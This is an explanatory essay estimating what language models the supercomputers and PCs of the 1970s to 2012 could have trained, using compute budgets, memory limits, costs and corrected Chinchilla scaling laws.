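# Could modern language model methods have worked on the computers of earlier decades?

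## What the question asks and the ideas needed to answer it

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the words that might come next in a text. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT are neural networks, whose output depends on many adjustable numbers. In training, a computer sets these numbers by working through examples. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and today's computers are far faster than those of earlier decades. But researchers have also changed their methods, and because methods and computers improved together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. One way to separate their effects is to consider what language models people could have trained or run on the computers of the 1970s, the 1990s or the 2000s if they had known what engineers know now.

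A supercomputer from 2005 may have been fast enough to train GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which was among the first language models to impress the wider public. The blogger dynomight estimates that training it took very roughly 10²¹ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. By late 2005, IBM's BlueGene/L supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ of these per second. At that speed, it could have done the arithmetic in about 41 days, although nobody at the time knew how to build GPT-2.

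That comparison is about whether an old machine, given the methods and some text, could have trained a model from scratch. Whether it could have run a model trained on modern hardware and carried back as a finished file is a separate question. Running a model takes far less arithmetic than training one, so an old machine may have been able to run a model it could not feasibly have trained. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected robots to work this way, with large computers at the factory doing the learning and modest processors running copies of the result.

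Even if a machine of 2005 could have trained GPT-2, people would first have had to discover the methods without today's hardware to experiment on. Dynomight points out that in 2000 researchers did not know how to improve language models much, what a good one would cost, or how good it would be. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that many of the essential ideas date from the 1950s and 1960s, and that more computing power would have led to the rest sooner. If that is right, slow hardware also helped delay the discovery of the methods, and imagining modern methods on old computers leaves out that delay.

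### How a language model learns

In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the central idea as learning by repeatedly guessing the next word in a very large body of text. This simple task can teach a program a lot. A program that reliably completes "The square root of 4 is" must have stored some arithmetic, and one that completes a sentence naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* must have stored a fact about Virginia Woolf. To generate text, the program picks a word according to the probabilities it predicts, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again.

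The smallest complete example is probably Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, which is 200 lines of ordinary code. It learns to invent first names from a list of about 32,000 real ones. Its tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes, are the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name. Larger models use words or pieces of words as tokens, with vocabularies of around 100,000. The number of tokens that a model sees in training is usually written D.

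Karpathy's model has 4,192 parameters, or adjustable numbers, and GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion. Their number is usually written N, and their starting values are random. At each step the program takes a name, computes probabilities for each next letter, and compares them with the letters that actually follow. The loss scores this comparison as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. One that gives 27 tokens equal probability has a loss of about 3.3, the negative natural logarithm of 1/27.

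The program then works backwards through its arithmetic to find how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. This procedure is called backpropagation. An optimiser, the rule for making the adjustments, changes each parameter slightly to lower the loss, and the program repeats the cycle with another name. After 1,000 steps the loss is down to about 2.37, which means the model's uncertainty is about that of an even choice among eleven letters instead of 27. By then it produces names like "kamon", "karia" and "anna".

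Loss is useful for a historical estimate because it falls predictably as models get larger. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that simple formulas fitted the results. In their fit, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, provided that data and training time do not hold the model back. With such formulas, known as scaling laws, we can guess the loss of a model that nobody has trained, including one sized for a computer from an earlier decade. Scaling laws alone do not show what a model with that loss could do.

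### What training and running cost

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying a number by a parameter and adding the result to a running sum. We can therefore estimate how much arithmetic a model needs by counting the operations for one parameter. If the parameter is 3 and the incoming number is 2, the computer multiplies them to get 6 and adds the 6 to the sum, which makes two operations.

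In training, the backward pass comes next. Suppose the computer has already found that raising the sum slightly would raise the loss by half as much. It multiplies 0.5 by the incoming number, 2, to find how sensitive the loss is to the parameter. It then multiplies 0.5 by the parameter, 3, to find how sensitive the loss is to the incoming number. This second result is used to correct the earlier parts of the network. The computer adds each product to a running total. That makes four more operations, for six in all.

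Running a model therefore takes about 2N FLOP for every token it reads or writes, and training it takes about 6ND FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues used both estimates, and *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing computer code, derives the same factors of two and six.

If names average six letters, training Karpathy's model on 1,000 names involves about 7,000 predictions, or seven per name counting the end marker. With 4,192 parameters, that takes about 6 × 4,192 × 7,000, or 180 million FLOP. A computer running at a million FLOP per second would finish in about three minutes. The trained model needs about 8,400 FLOP per letter, so the same computer could generate more than a hundred letters a second.

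The example also shows that a program can run far below a machine's rated speed. Karpathy reports that the script takes about a minute on a MacBook, which implies three million useful FLOP per second. This is a tiny fraction of what the laptop's processor can do, because the code is written for clarity and handles one number at a time. The share of rated speed that a real run achieves is called its utilisation, and the estimate of 41 days for BlueGene/L assumes 100% utilisation.

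The two rules together imply that training a model on D tokens takes as much arithmetic as generating 3D tokens with the finished model. Training on ten billion tokens therefore takes as much arithmetic as generating thirty billion, which is far more than any one person will ever generate with the model. A model of GPT-2's size needs about three billion FLOP per token, so a computer that does a billion FLOP per second could in principle generate one token every three seconds. The computer would also need three billion bytes of memory to hold all the parameters at two bytes each.

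Both rules leave out some of the computation, and the omissions matter more for old computers than for new ones. They ignore the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of text in view. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, dropped this term because it was typically less than 10% of the total in the models it considered. The version that Kaplan and colleagues use also omits the final step of scoring every token in the vocabulary. Either omission can cause a large error in small models. One of the smallest networks Kaplan and colleagues studied had two layers, each 128 numbers wide, which gives about 390,000 parameters in N as they count it. With their usual 1,024 tokens in view, the comparisons add two-thirds to the 2N operations that the rule counts for running it. Scoring a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens takes about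 sixteen times as many operations as that 2N.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a general formula in which both extra terms also shrink relative to 2N as models grow. Anyone building a model for a 1980s computer would therefore have wanted a small vocabulary and a short context, as in Karpathy's program. Applying 6ND to a tiny model with modern settings will underestimate the training compute.

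### What "today's methods" includes

The phrase "modern language model methods" covers much more than the network design. Some of these methods could be passed to an earlier decade as a set of instructions, but others need text or models that did not exist yet.

| Method | What it does | What it needs besides the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (the Transformer, 2017) | Lets each token draw directly on the others | Nothing |
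| Optimiser (Adam, Muon) | Sets the size and direction of each parameter's adjustment | Spare memory |
| Tokeniser | Merges common letter sequences into single tokens | Some text to count |
| Scaling recipe | Splits a fixed amount of training arithmetic between N and D | Nothing, once someone has fitted it |
| Data filtering | Drops duplicates and poor pages | A large stock of text, and often a later model to judge it |
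| Distillation | Trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one | The stronger model |
| Post-training | Turns a text predictor into an assistant | Example conversations and a way to score answers |
| Reasoning at length | Has the model write out many steps before it answers | A capable model, and many more tokens per answer |

The first four rows are close to pure ideas. Karpathy's 200 lines contain a working Transformer and the Adam optimiser, and a competent programmer of 1975 could have followed a printed explanation of both. But Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, which triples the storage needed for the parameters alone, and memory was scarce. The scaling recipe is easy to write down, but it had to be fitted to the results of many training runs. The Mintlify-hosted documentation for nanochat, Karpathy's kit for training small models, reduces it to a default of 10.5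 tokens per parameter. A visitor from the future could have passed that on in a sentence, though someone would still have needed to check whether it holds for very small models.

Some filtering, such as removing duplicate pages, requires no new knowledge, but some of the best current collections depend on later models. FineWeb-Edu, which nanochat used in early 2026, is a set of web pages selected for educational value. A large language model rated a sample of pages, and a smaller program trained on those ratings then rated the rest.

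Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a bigger one, called the teacher. People in 1995 could have done this with models from their own time, but they had no teacher of today's quality. If someone sent back a library of text written by a modern model, a model trained on it would benefit from all the computation used to train the teacher. That case is worth considering, but it falls between training a model then and running one trained now, so it should not count as evidence that the methods alone would have been enough.

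Post-training begins, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, with further training on instructions paired with suitable responses. People could have written such pairs in any decade. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and learns from their scores. Karpathy lists people, another model or an algorithm as possible scorers. Only scoring by another model depends on having a modern model. In principle, a model on an older computer could also reason at length, but training can strengthen this reasoning only where the model already gets some answers right. By the 2N rule, a reply that uses a thousand times as many tokens also takes about a thousand times as much computation, so a reply that took seconds on a slow machine could take hours with long reasoning.

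Some of the recent savings in training cost would have been impossible in earlier decades because they depend on newer hardware. Karpathy's post *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) reports training a model for 73 dollars that matches GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests, compared with about 43,000 dollars for GPT-2 in 2019. It attributes the savings to better chips, software tuned to those chips, better algorithms and better data. Only the algorithms, and perhaps some of the data, could have been used in 2005, and some of the algorithmic improvements save much less on small runs than on large ones.

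### McCarthy and Moravec

People were arguing over whether old computers were fast enough for artificial intelligence long before GPT-2. John McCarthy, who named the field, thought they were. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier, in the late 1970s, had been "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". This reflected his view that when a computer needs a vast amount of arithmetic to match a person at some task, its programmers have not understood how the task is done. He expected chess programs to play at human level one day with far less calculation than those of 2007.

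Moravec was McCarthy's student, and his work on computer vision led him to the opposite conclusion. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared the laboratory's PDP-10 computer with the human visual system. He estimated that the visual system applies ten thousand simple operations, such as sharpening edges, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10 would have needed 160 seconds for one such operation, making it too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. He reduced this factor to about 100,000 because a flexible computer need not process every part of every picture. For intelligence as a whole, he put the gap at a factor of a million. By 1998 his target was 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), and he expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s.

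McCarthy and Moravec disagreed less than these statements suggest. In a May 1976 memo, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy replied that existing ideas might fail even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. But he granted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. Moravec did not regard power as a substitute for ideas. He thought faster machines would let researchers try competing schemes that were then impractical, and that the results would suggest improvements.

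Evidence from language models can test these positions only in part. McCarthy claimed that some adequate program existed, whether or not anyone knew it. He could be right even if a computer of 1977 turns out to be far too slow to train a useful Transformer, because a method that needed less computation might still have worked on it. The 6ND rule bears more directly on Moravec's estimates of how much computing power was missing. His point about experiments concerns how methods are discovered, and it could hold even if the old machines had been fast enough.

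## How much computation earlier machines could supply

The amount of arithmetic a computer could put into training equals its rated speed times its utilisation times the number of seconds it runs. In late 2005, BlueGene/L did 280.6 trillion FLOP per second on Linpack, the standard speed test for supercomputers. A training program that kept up 30% of that speed for a year, or about 31.6 million seconds, would have done 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the same pace, training GPT-2 would have taken about four and a half months, compared with dynomight's estimate of 41 days at full speed.

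Linpack measures how fast a computer solves a large set of simultaneous linear equations. Most of the work is multiplying numbers and adding up the results, as in a neural network, so a Linpack speed is a better guide to how fast a computer could train one than the manufacturer's rated peak, which is calculated rather than measured. Dongarra (2001), in *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*, describes the peak as a rate that the manufacturer guarantees no program will exceed.

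Real programs can run far below a computer's peak speed. Dongarra's tables include the Cray-1S, a slightly later version of the Cray-1, with a peak of 160 million FLOP per second. When programmers could rewrite the software to suit the machine, it solved 1,000 equations at 110 million FLOP per second. On a smaller test with 100 equations, where the rules forbade any change to the code, it ran at only 12 million in 1983. A later compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, raised that to 27 million. The same design therefore reached between 8% and 69% of its peak, depending on the size of the problem and how well the software suited the hardware.

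Taking 30% of the Linpack speed is therefore a guess, but not an excessive one. For Titan, a 2012 supercomputer, it equals about 20% of peak speed, and MIT FutureTech assumes 25%. A team that knew its machine well might have doubled the 30%, and a program poorly suited to the hardware could have reached only a small fraction of it.

### Budgets for a year of training

The Cray-1, first shipped in 1976, had a single, very fast processor. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research, which used one, gives its peak speed as 160 million FLOP per second in *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3*. Later supercomputers divided the work among many processors. The CM-5 at Los Alamos had 1,024 and ran the Linpack benchmark at 59.7 billion FLOP per second, less than half its peak, according to *CM-5/1024* from TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest computers twice a year. ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National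 Laboratories, was the first machine to pass a trillion FLOP per second. TOP500 lists it at 1.068 trillion in June 1997.

Japan's Earth Simulator reached 35.86 trillion FLOP per second in 2002, almost five times the speed of the previous leader (TOP500, *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*). BlueGene/L reached 280.6 trillion in 2005, when the second-fastest machine reached a third of that speed (TOP500, 2005). Roadrunner, which used advanced versions of the processor in Sony's PlayStation 3, made the first Linpack run above 1,000 trillion (TOP500, *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009*). Titan reached 17,590 trillion in 2012 (TOP500, *Highlights*). It paired ordinary processors with GPUs, the graphics chips that most AI developers now use for training.

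Ordinary computers were far slower. Dongarra's 100-equation test gives speeds for three of them. For a gaming PC of 2012, a fair proxy is the peak speed of one GTX 580 graphics card, which Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, puts at 1.58 trillion operations per second.

| Machine | Year | Speed used (FLOP per second) | One year at 30% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 1.6 × 10⁸ (peak) | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
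| CM-5 | 1993 | 6.0 × 10¹⁰ | 5.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 1.07 × 10¹² | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 3.4 × 10²⁰ |
| BlueGene/L | 2005 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 2.7 × 10²¹ |
| Roadrunner | 2008 | 1.03 × 10¹⁵ | 9.7 × 10²¹ |
| Titan | 2012 | 1.76 × 10¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| IBM PC with a maths chip | early 1980s | 1.2 × 10⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| PC with a 133 MHz Pentium | mid-1990s | 1.9 × 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
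| PC with a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 | about 2001 | 6.8 × 10⁸ | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| PC with a GTX 580 | 2012 | 1.6 × 10¹² (peak) | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |

Home computers of the 1970s would come below all of these. They were slower than the original Apple Macintosh of 1984, which had no floating-point chip and ran Dongarra's test at 3,800 FLOP per second. At 30% of that speed, it would perform less than 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP in a year.

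Some entries depend on which figure one picks. If the Cray-1 had matched the Cray-1S's 110 million on Linpack, its budget would fall to 1.0 × 10¹⁵. The ASCI Red figure comes from a run on part of the machine. *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* reports that the complete system reached 1.34 trillion the same month, and Dongarra lists 2.38 trillion for the machine after Intel fitted faster processors. These differences are small compared with the factor of 110 million between the Cray-1 and Titan.

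A gaming PC from 2012 could supply roughly as much computation as ASCI Red, the fastest computer in the world fifteen years earlier. A PC from 2001 could supply about four times as much as a Cray-1.

Extending a run beyond a year adds arithmetic only in proportion to the time, and supercomputers were getting faster much more quickly than that. Five years on ASCI Red from 1997 would have produced about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Earth Simulator could have done the same work in under two months in 2002, so a team would have done better to wait for the newer machine.

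### Memory

Besides enough computation, training requires enough memory to hold the model. With Adam, the computer stores at least four numbers for every parameter: the parameter itself, its two running averages and its gradient, which is the latest correction calculated for it. At four bytes each, these take 16 bytes per parameter. Many current programs store some of these numbers in two bytes but keep an extra, more precise copy of the parameters, so they also use about 16 bytes per parameter.

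NCAR's Cray-1 had eight megabytes of memory, enough for 500,000 parameters if nothing else needed space. It was fast enough to train a model about ten times that size in a year, at nanochat's default of 10.5 tokens per parameter. At first sight, memory was a much tighter limit than arithmetic.

A skilled programmer could have trained a model too big for the Cray's memory by keeping it on disk. The computer had sixteen disk drives, each of which held 300 megabytes and could transfer 4.5 megabytes per second. A model with five million parameters needs 80 megabytes, so it would have fitted on a single drive, and the program could have brought it into memory one layer at a time. Copying 80 megabytes in and out again takes about 36 seconds. If the program adjusted the parameters once for every 1,000 tokens, each adjustment would require 6 × 5 million × 1,000, or 30 billion FLOP. That takes just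 over ten minutes at 30% of the Cray's peak speed, so the copying would have added about 6%. The actual delay would have been somewhat larger, because the program has to fetch the parameters a second time for the backward pass and also needs room for intermediate results.

By the 1990s the largest machines had more than enough memory. Sources disagree about how much ASCI Red had at first. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* gives 1,212 gigabytes for the original machine, while Sandia National Laboratories, which ran it, reports that a later upgrade doubled the memory to about that amount. Even 600 gigabytes, the lower figure, would hold 37 billion parameters. A model sized for a year of ASCI Red's computation would have needed about 1% of that memory.

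However, no single processor could directly access all of that memory. ASCI Red had 4,536 compute nodes with around 130 megabytes each, so even a modest model would have had to be split across dozens of them. Titan's GPUs had six gigabytes each, according to *Titan Takes #1 Spot on Top500 List with 17.59 Petaflops in LINPACK* (Shimpi, 2012). That is enough for about 375 million parameters before the program must divide the model or use slower memory elsewhere in the machine.

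### Networks, precision and breakdowns

Processors that share a job have to exchange results, and they do no useful arithmetic while they wait for each other. According to Dongarra's report, the Intel Delta, a parallel computer with 512 processors, took 22 seconds to solve 1,000 equations with one processor and 1.5 seconds with all of them. Using all 512 made it only about 15 times as fast because each processor had too little to do between exchanges.

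Bigger problems waste less time in this way. ASCI Red reached half its Linpack speed only with about 53,400 equations, and programmers used 215,000 for the official result. In training, programmers can make each piece of work larger by giving each group of processors its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. The groups then need to combine their corrections only once per adjustment. Beyond a certain amount of text per adjustment, however, adding more improves each adjustment only slightly, and much of the extra arithmetic is wasted. A small model on thousands of processors could reach that point early, so the 30% assumption is less certain for ASCI Red than for the Cray-1.

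Numerical precision mostly favours the older machines. Linpack requires high precision, usually 64-bit numbers, but neural networks train well with 32 bits, and developers now commonly use 16. A chip designed for shorter numbers can process more of them at once. According to Epoch AI, the GTX 580 does 1.58 trillion FLOP per second with 32-bit numbers and 0.198 trillion with 64-bit ones, an eightfold difference. The Linpack figure may therefore understate what Titan, which also relied on GPUs, could have done in training. The Cray-1 did its arithmetic on 64-bit words, so shorter numbers would have saved memory but no time.

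Numerical precision also complicates comparisons with the present. MIT FutureTech uses a peak of 990 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100, a current AI chip. That rate is for 16-bit numbers, so part of the chip's lead over an old supercomputer comes from using less precise arithmetic.

Breakdowns would also have interrupted a year-long run on NCAR's Cray-1, perhaps a hundred times. The machine usually ran for several days between failures, most of which came from the disks. NCAR's previous computer, a CDC 7600, failed at least once a day and often four or five times. Writing the Cray-1's full eight megabytes of memory to disk takes about two seconds, so the program could have saved its progress every hour. If the machine failed every three days, the run would lose half an hour of work per failure on average, or less than 1% of the total.

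A machine with thousands of processors has more parts that can fail. Intel designed ASCI Red so that a broken component stopped only the application using it, and the machine kept 16 spare nodes ready. In a laboratory with many users, this protected everyone else's work, but it would have done less for a training run across the whole machine, because any processor failure would have stopped the run. After each failure, the operators would have had to swap in a spare and restart from the last saved copy.

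### The largest training run possible in 2012

Epoch AI has tried to account for several of these limits together. It built a simulator that estimates how fast a training run would go on a given set of chips, including time spent moving data, and used it to estimate how large a run would have been possible in 2012 on the GTX 580 graphics card. Two of these cards trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in neural networks, in five or six days.

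About 16 million cards could have supplied 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. At 300 dollars each, the cards would have cost around 5 billion dollars, compared with roughly 400 million for the chips that trained GPT-4.

The simulated run uses 1,024 copies of the model, each working on different text. Each copy is divided into 32 groups of layers, and 512 cards share the work within each group, for a total of 16.8 million cards. Epoch AI looked for the largest run in which the cards keep at least 80% of the best utilisation they could sustain, regardless of cost.

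Cards from 2012 could work together on this scale even though their connections were slow. Epoch AI assumes one gigabyte per second between computers, compared with 100 for the H100, but the H100 also does arithmetic more than 600 times as fast. Relative to its arithmetic speed, the old card had about six times as much network capacity as the H100, or three times after allowing for its numbers being twice as long. When copies of a model combine their corrections, each card must send and receive at least eight bytes for every parameter it handles, and it does six FLOP per parameter for every token. Over a one-gigabyte-per-second link, the exchange therefore takes as long as the arithmetic for about 2,000 tokens. The delay becomes small if each copy processes many times that number of tokens between exchanges.

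Epoch AI marks several inputs as guesses, including the time a message takes to cross the network, the delay in starting each matrix multiplication, and the assumption that a single card can sustain 85% of its peak. The 5 billion dollars covers only the cards, not the computers that house them, the network, the buildings or the electricity.

The simulator's listed settings don't include hardware failures, which would be frequent with 16.8 million cards. If a card lasted ten years on average, one would fail about every 19 seconds. Titan, the fastest computer of the time, had 18,688 GPUs, so the simulated cluster is about 900 times larger than anything engineers had managed to keep running. The simulation is good evidence that the chips and links of 2012 were fast enough to work together, but it doesn't show that anyone could have operated a cluster of this size.

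### What the computing would have cost

The supercomputers in the table were expensive and already in heavy use. NCAR paid 8.86 million dollars for its Cray-1 and disks. It bought the machine because its existing computer was so overloaded that the wait for results had become intolerable. Using the Cray-1 to train a language model for a year would have kept climate scientists from using it.

The Earth Simulator cost 60 billion yen. BlueGene/L cost 290 million dollars, according to dynomight, and Roadrunner cost 100 million dollars, according to Oil IT Journal's *TOP500—Department of Energy’s ‘Roadrunner’ breaks petaflop*. Training GPT-2 on BlueGene/L would have taken four and a half months. If the machine's price is spread over seven years, that time would have cost about 16 million dollars, compared with about 43,000 dollars for the actual training run in 2019.

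Prices rose much less than speed. Titan cost 97 million dollars, eleven times as much as NCAR's Cray-1 without adjusting for inflation, and supplied 110 million times as much arithmetic per year. Titan's 8.2 megawatts of electricity would have cost about 4.3 million dollars a year at the six cents per kilowatt-hour that MIT FutureTech assumes.

MIT FutureTech also calculated what a much larger model, needing 10²⁶ FLOP, would have cost on hardware from three periods. The first machine was ENIAC, the US Army's computer of 1946, which did about 500 FLOP per second and cost 487,000 dollars. Running continuously for nine years, ENIAC would have done 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the model would have required about 700 trillion ENIACs running for that long. Including electricity, this would have cost about 9 × 10²¹ dollars in today's money, or 70 million times the world's current annual output.

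The job would cost 12 billion dollars on Titan. By MIT FutureTech's inputs, that would pay for about 67 Titans running for seven years. Finishing within one year would take about 470 Titans. These figures assume 25% utilisation, which MIT FutureTech chose after two language models rated it historically reasonable. At the slightly lower rate in the table, the job would take 600 Titans a year. The same computation now costs about 105 million dollars on H100s rented at 1.50 dollars an hour and running at 40% utilisation.

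Titan and the GTX 580 date from the same year, but Titan cost about nineteen times as much per unit of peak speed. The difference comes partly from comparing a complete supercomputer with bare graphics cards, and partly from comparing 64-bit with 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's total still reaches 5 billion dollars because its run has to finish in three months, while MIT FutureTech has the Titans run for seven years.

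MIT FutureTech's article overstates the fall in cost from ENIAC to Titan by a factor of a thousand. It describes the fall as 719 trillion-fold, but 9 × 10²¹ divided by 12 billion is about 719 billion. From Titan to the H100, the cost falls by a factor of 114, so the first fall is about 6 billion times as large as the second, rather than the 6 trillion given in the article.

The mistake undermines one of the article's conclusions. MIT FutureTech assumes that investment in AI models grew by a factor of 1.5 a year between 1946 and 2012, which compounds to a factor of about 420 billion. With the wrong figure, hardware efficiency appears to have grown almost 2,000 times more than investment. Correcting it reduces this to 1.7 times. The growth rate is also doubtful as a measure of money, since it would turn one dollar in 1946 into 420 billion dollars by 2012. It looks more like growth in the total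 arithmetic used for training, which already includes the gains from better hardware. These corrections don't make the model affordable in 1946, but the comparison is not evidence that hardware efficiency far outpaced spending before 2012.

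## What language model each machine could have trained, and what it could have done

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP, so a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. A year on ASCI Red, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP, would have been enough to train ten billion parameters on 170 million tokens, or ten million parameters on 170 billion tokens. Both would have been poor choices, because the larger model would have had too little text to set its parameters well, and the smaller one would have had too few parameters to make use of its text. To find the best model for each machine, we need to know how the loss depends on N and D together.

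### The best split between parameters and text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 Transformers, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

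The formula has held up, but the published coefficients were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the coefficients fitted them badly. The program that searched for the best values had stopped too early, and rounding made the problem worse. The corrected version is:

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

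For a model with 290 million parameters trained on 5.8 billion tokens, the three terms are 1.82, 0.55 and 0.56. They add up to a loss of 2.93, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among 19 equally likely tokens.

The same formula gives the best split of the budget between model size and text. If we make the model 1% larger, we have to cut the text by about 1% to stay within the budget. The second term then falls by 0.348% and the third rises by 0.366%. At the best split these two changes cancel, so the two terms must be nearly equal, as they are in the example. Combining this condition with C = 6ND, where C is the training compute, gives N = 0.12 × (C/6)^0.513. The exponent is close to one half, so a hundred times more compute allows roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

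By this calculation, the best number of tokens per parameter is about 30 for the Cray-1's budget, 24 for ASCI Red's and 19 for Titan's. The usual rule of thumb is 20, or D = 20N, which gives C = 120N² and a best model size of the square root of C/120.

Hoffmann and colleagues also arrived at about 20 by two more direct methods. In one, they trained models of each size for different lengths of time. In the other, they trained models of many sizes with each of nine fixed amounts of compute and looked for the size that gave the lowest loss. They then tested the result by training a new model, Chinchilla, with as much compute as DeepMind had used for an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's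 60.0%.

The ratio of training tokens to parameters does not have to be exact. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the original work's parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used. Karpathy's nanochat uses 10.5 by default, partly because its parameters are not comparable with those of the Chinchilla models. Wang (2026) reports in *Nanochat* that about 55% of nanochat's parameters are in lookup tables that require almost no arithmetic. Even for an ordinary Transformer, the corrected formula implies that using 10.5 instead of 20 on ASCI Red's computing budget would raise the loss by only 0.4%.

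### Model sizes for the old supercomputers

Applying the rule to a year of training at 30% utilisation gives these models:

| Machine | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 (1976) | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 3.5 million | 71 million | 7.2 (unreliable) |
| CM-5 (1993) | 5.7 × 10¹⁷ | 69 million | 1.4 billion | 3.7 |
| ASCI Red (1997) | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 290 million | 5.8 billion | 2.9 |
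| Earth Simulator (2002) | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 billion | 34 billion | 2.4 |
| BlueGene/L (2005) | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 4.7 billion | 95 billion | 2.2 |
| Roadrunner (2008) | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 9.0 billion | 180 billion | 2.1 |
| Titan (2012) | 1.7 × 10²³ | 38 billion | 750 billion | 2.0 |

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives it a loss of 2.01, almost exactly the same as the Titan model's. A year on Titan could therefore have produced a model that predicts text about as well as GPT-3, with roughly half the compute. The difference in compute comes entirely from a better balance between model size and training text, because GPT-3 was very large for the amount of text it was trained on.

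These figures already assume modern methods. The formula is based on Transformers trained with a modern optimiser and tokeniser on text that DeepMind had filtered. Multiplying the budgets by the efficiency gained from the Transformer or from compute-optimal training would therefore count those improvements twice. Only improvements made since 2022 could be added.

The table also assumes that the owners wanted the lowest loss for their training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models take less computation to run. This would have made sense on a slow computer. Halving the size of the ASCI Red model and doubling its training text would have raised the loss by less than 1% and halved the arithmetic needed to generate each token.

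### Where the formula stops working

The nine fixed budgets in the original experiments ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The budgets for ASCI Red, the Earth Simulator and BlueGene/L fall within that range. Those for Roadrunner and Titan are above it, but the rule also passed a test with Chinchilla, which took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, more than three times Titan's budget. The CM-5's budget is about a tenth of the smallest of the nine. Its model would have been about as large as the smallest ones in the experiments, but would have been trained on less than a third as much text as any of them.

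The formula gives meaningless results at much smaller scales. For Karpathy's 4,192-parameter name generator, trained on about 7,000 tokens, it predicts a loss of about 110. The actual loss was 2.37, and random guessing would have given 3.3. Names spelled out in letters are much easier to predict than web text, but that does not explain so large an error, because random guessing would give a loss of only 10.4 even with the 32,168-token vocabulary of the original experiments.

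The Cray-1 lies between these cases. Its predicted loss of 7.2 is unreliable, because a model that small could not have used the original vocabulary. At 128 numbers per token, the token table alone would need 4.1 million parameters, more than the whole model has.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about small models. They found that regular scaling laws hold for models with as few as four million parameters, about the size of the Cray-1's model, but only if researchers very carefully tune the training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. When they tried 4 combinations of settings for each model size, they saw no pattern. With 64 the pattern was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate law. Small models were also more sensitive to bad settings. At four million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations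 came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

Tuning would have been a serious burden in 1976. If a team had divided its year on the Cray-1 equally among 256 trial runs, each run would have received 1/256 of the compute. By the square-root rule, the best model would have been a sixteenth of the size possible with a single year-long run, or about 220,000 parameters. A visitor from the future could have spared the team most of this tuning by bringing settings already tuned for a model of four million parameters, but general advice about Transformers would have helped much less.

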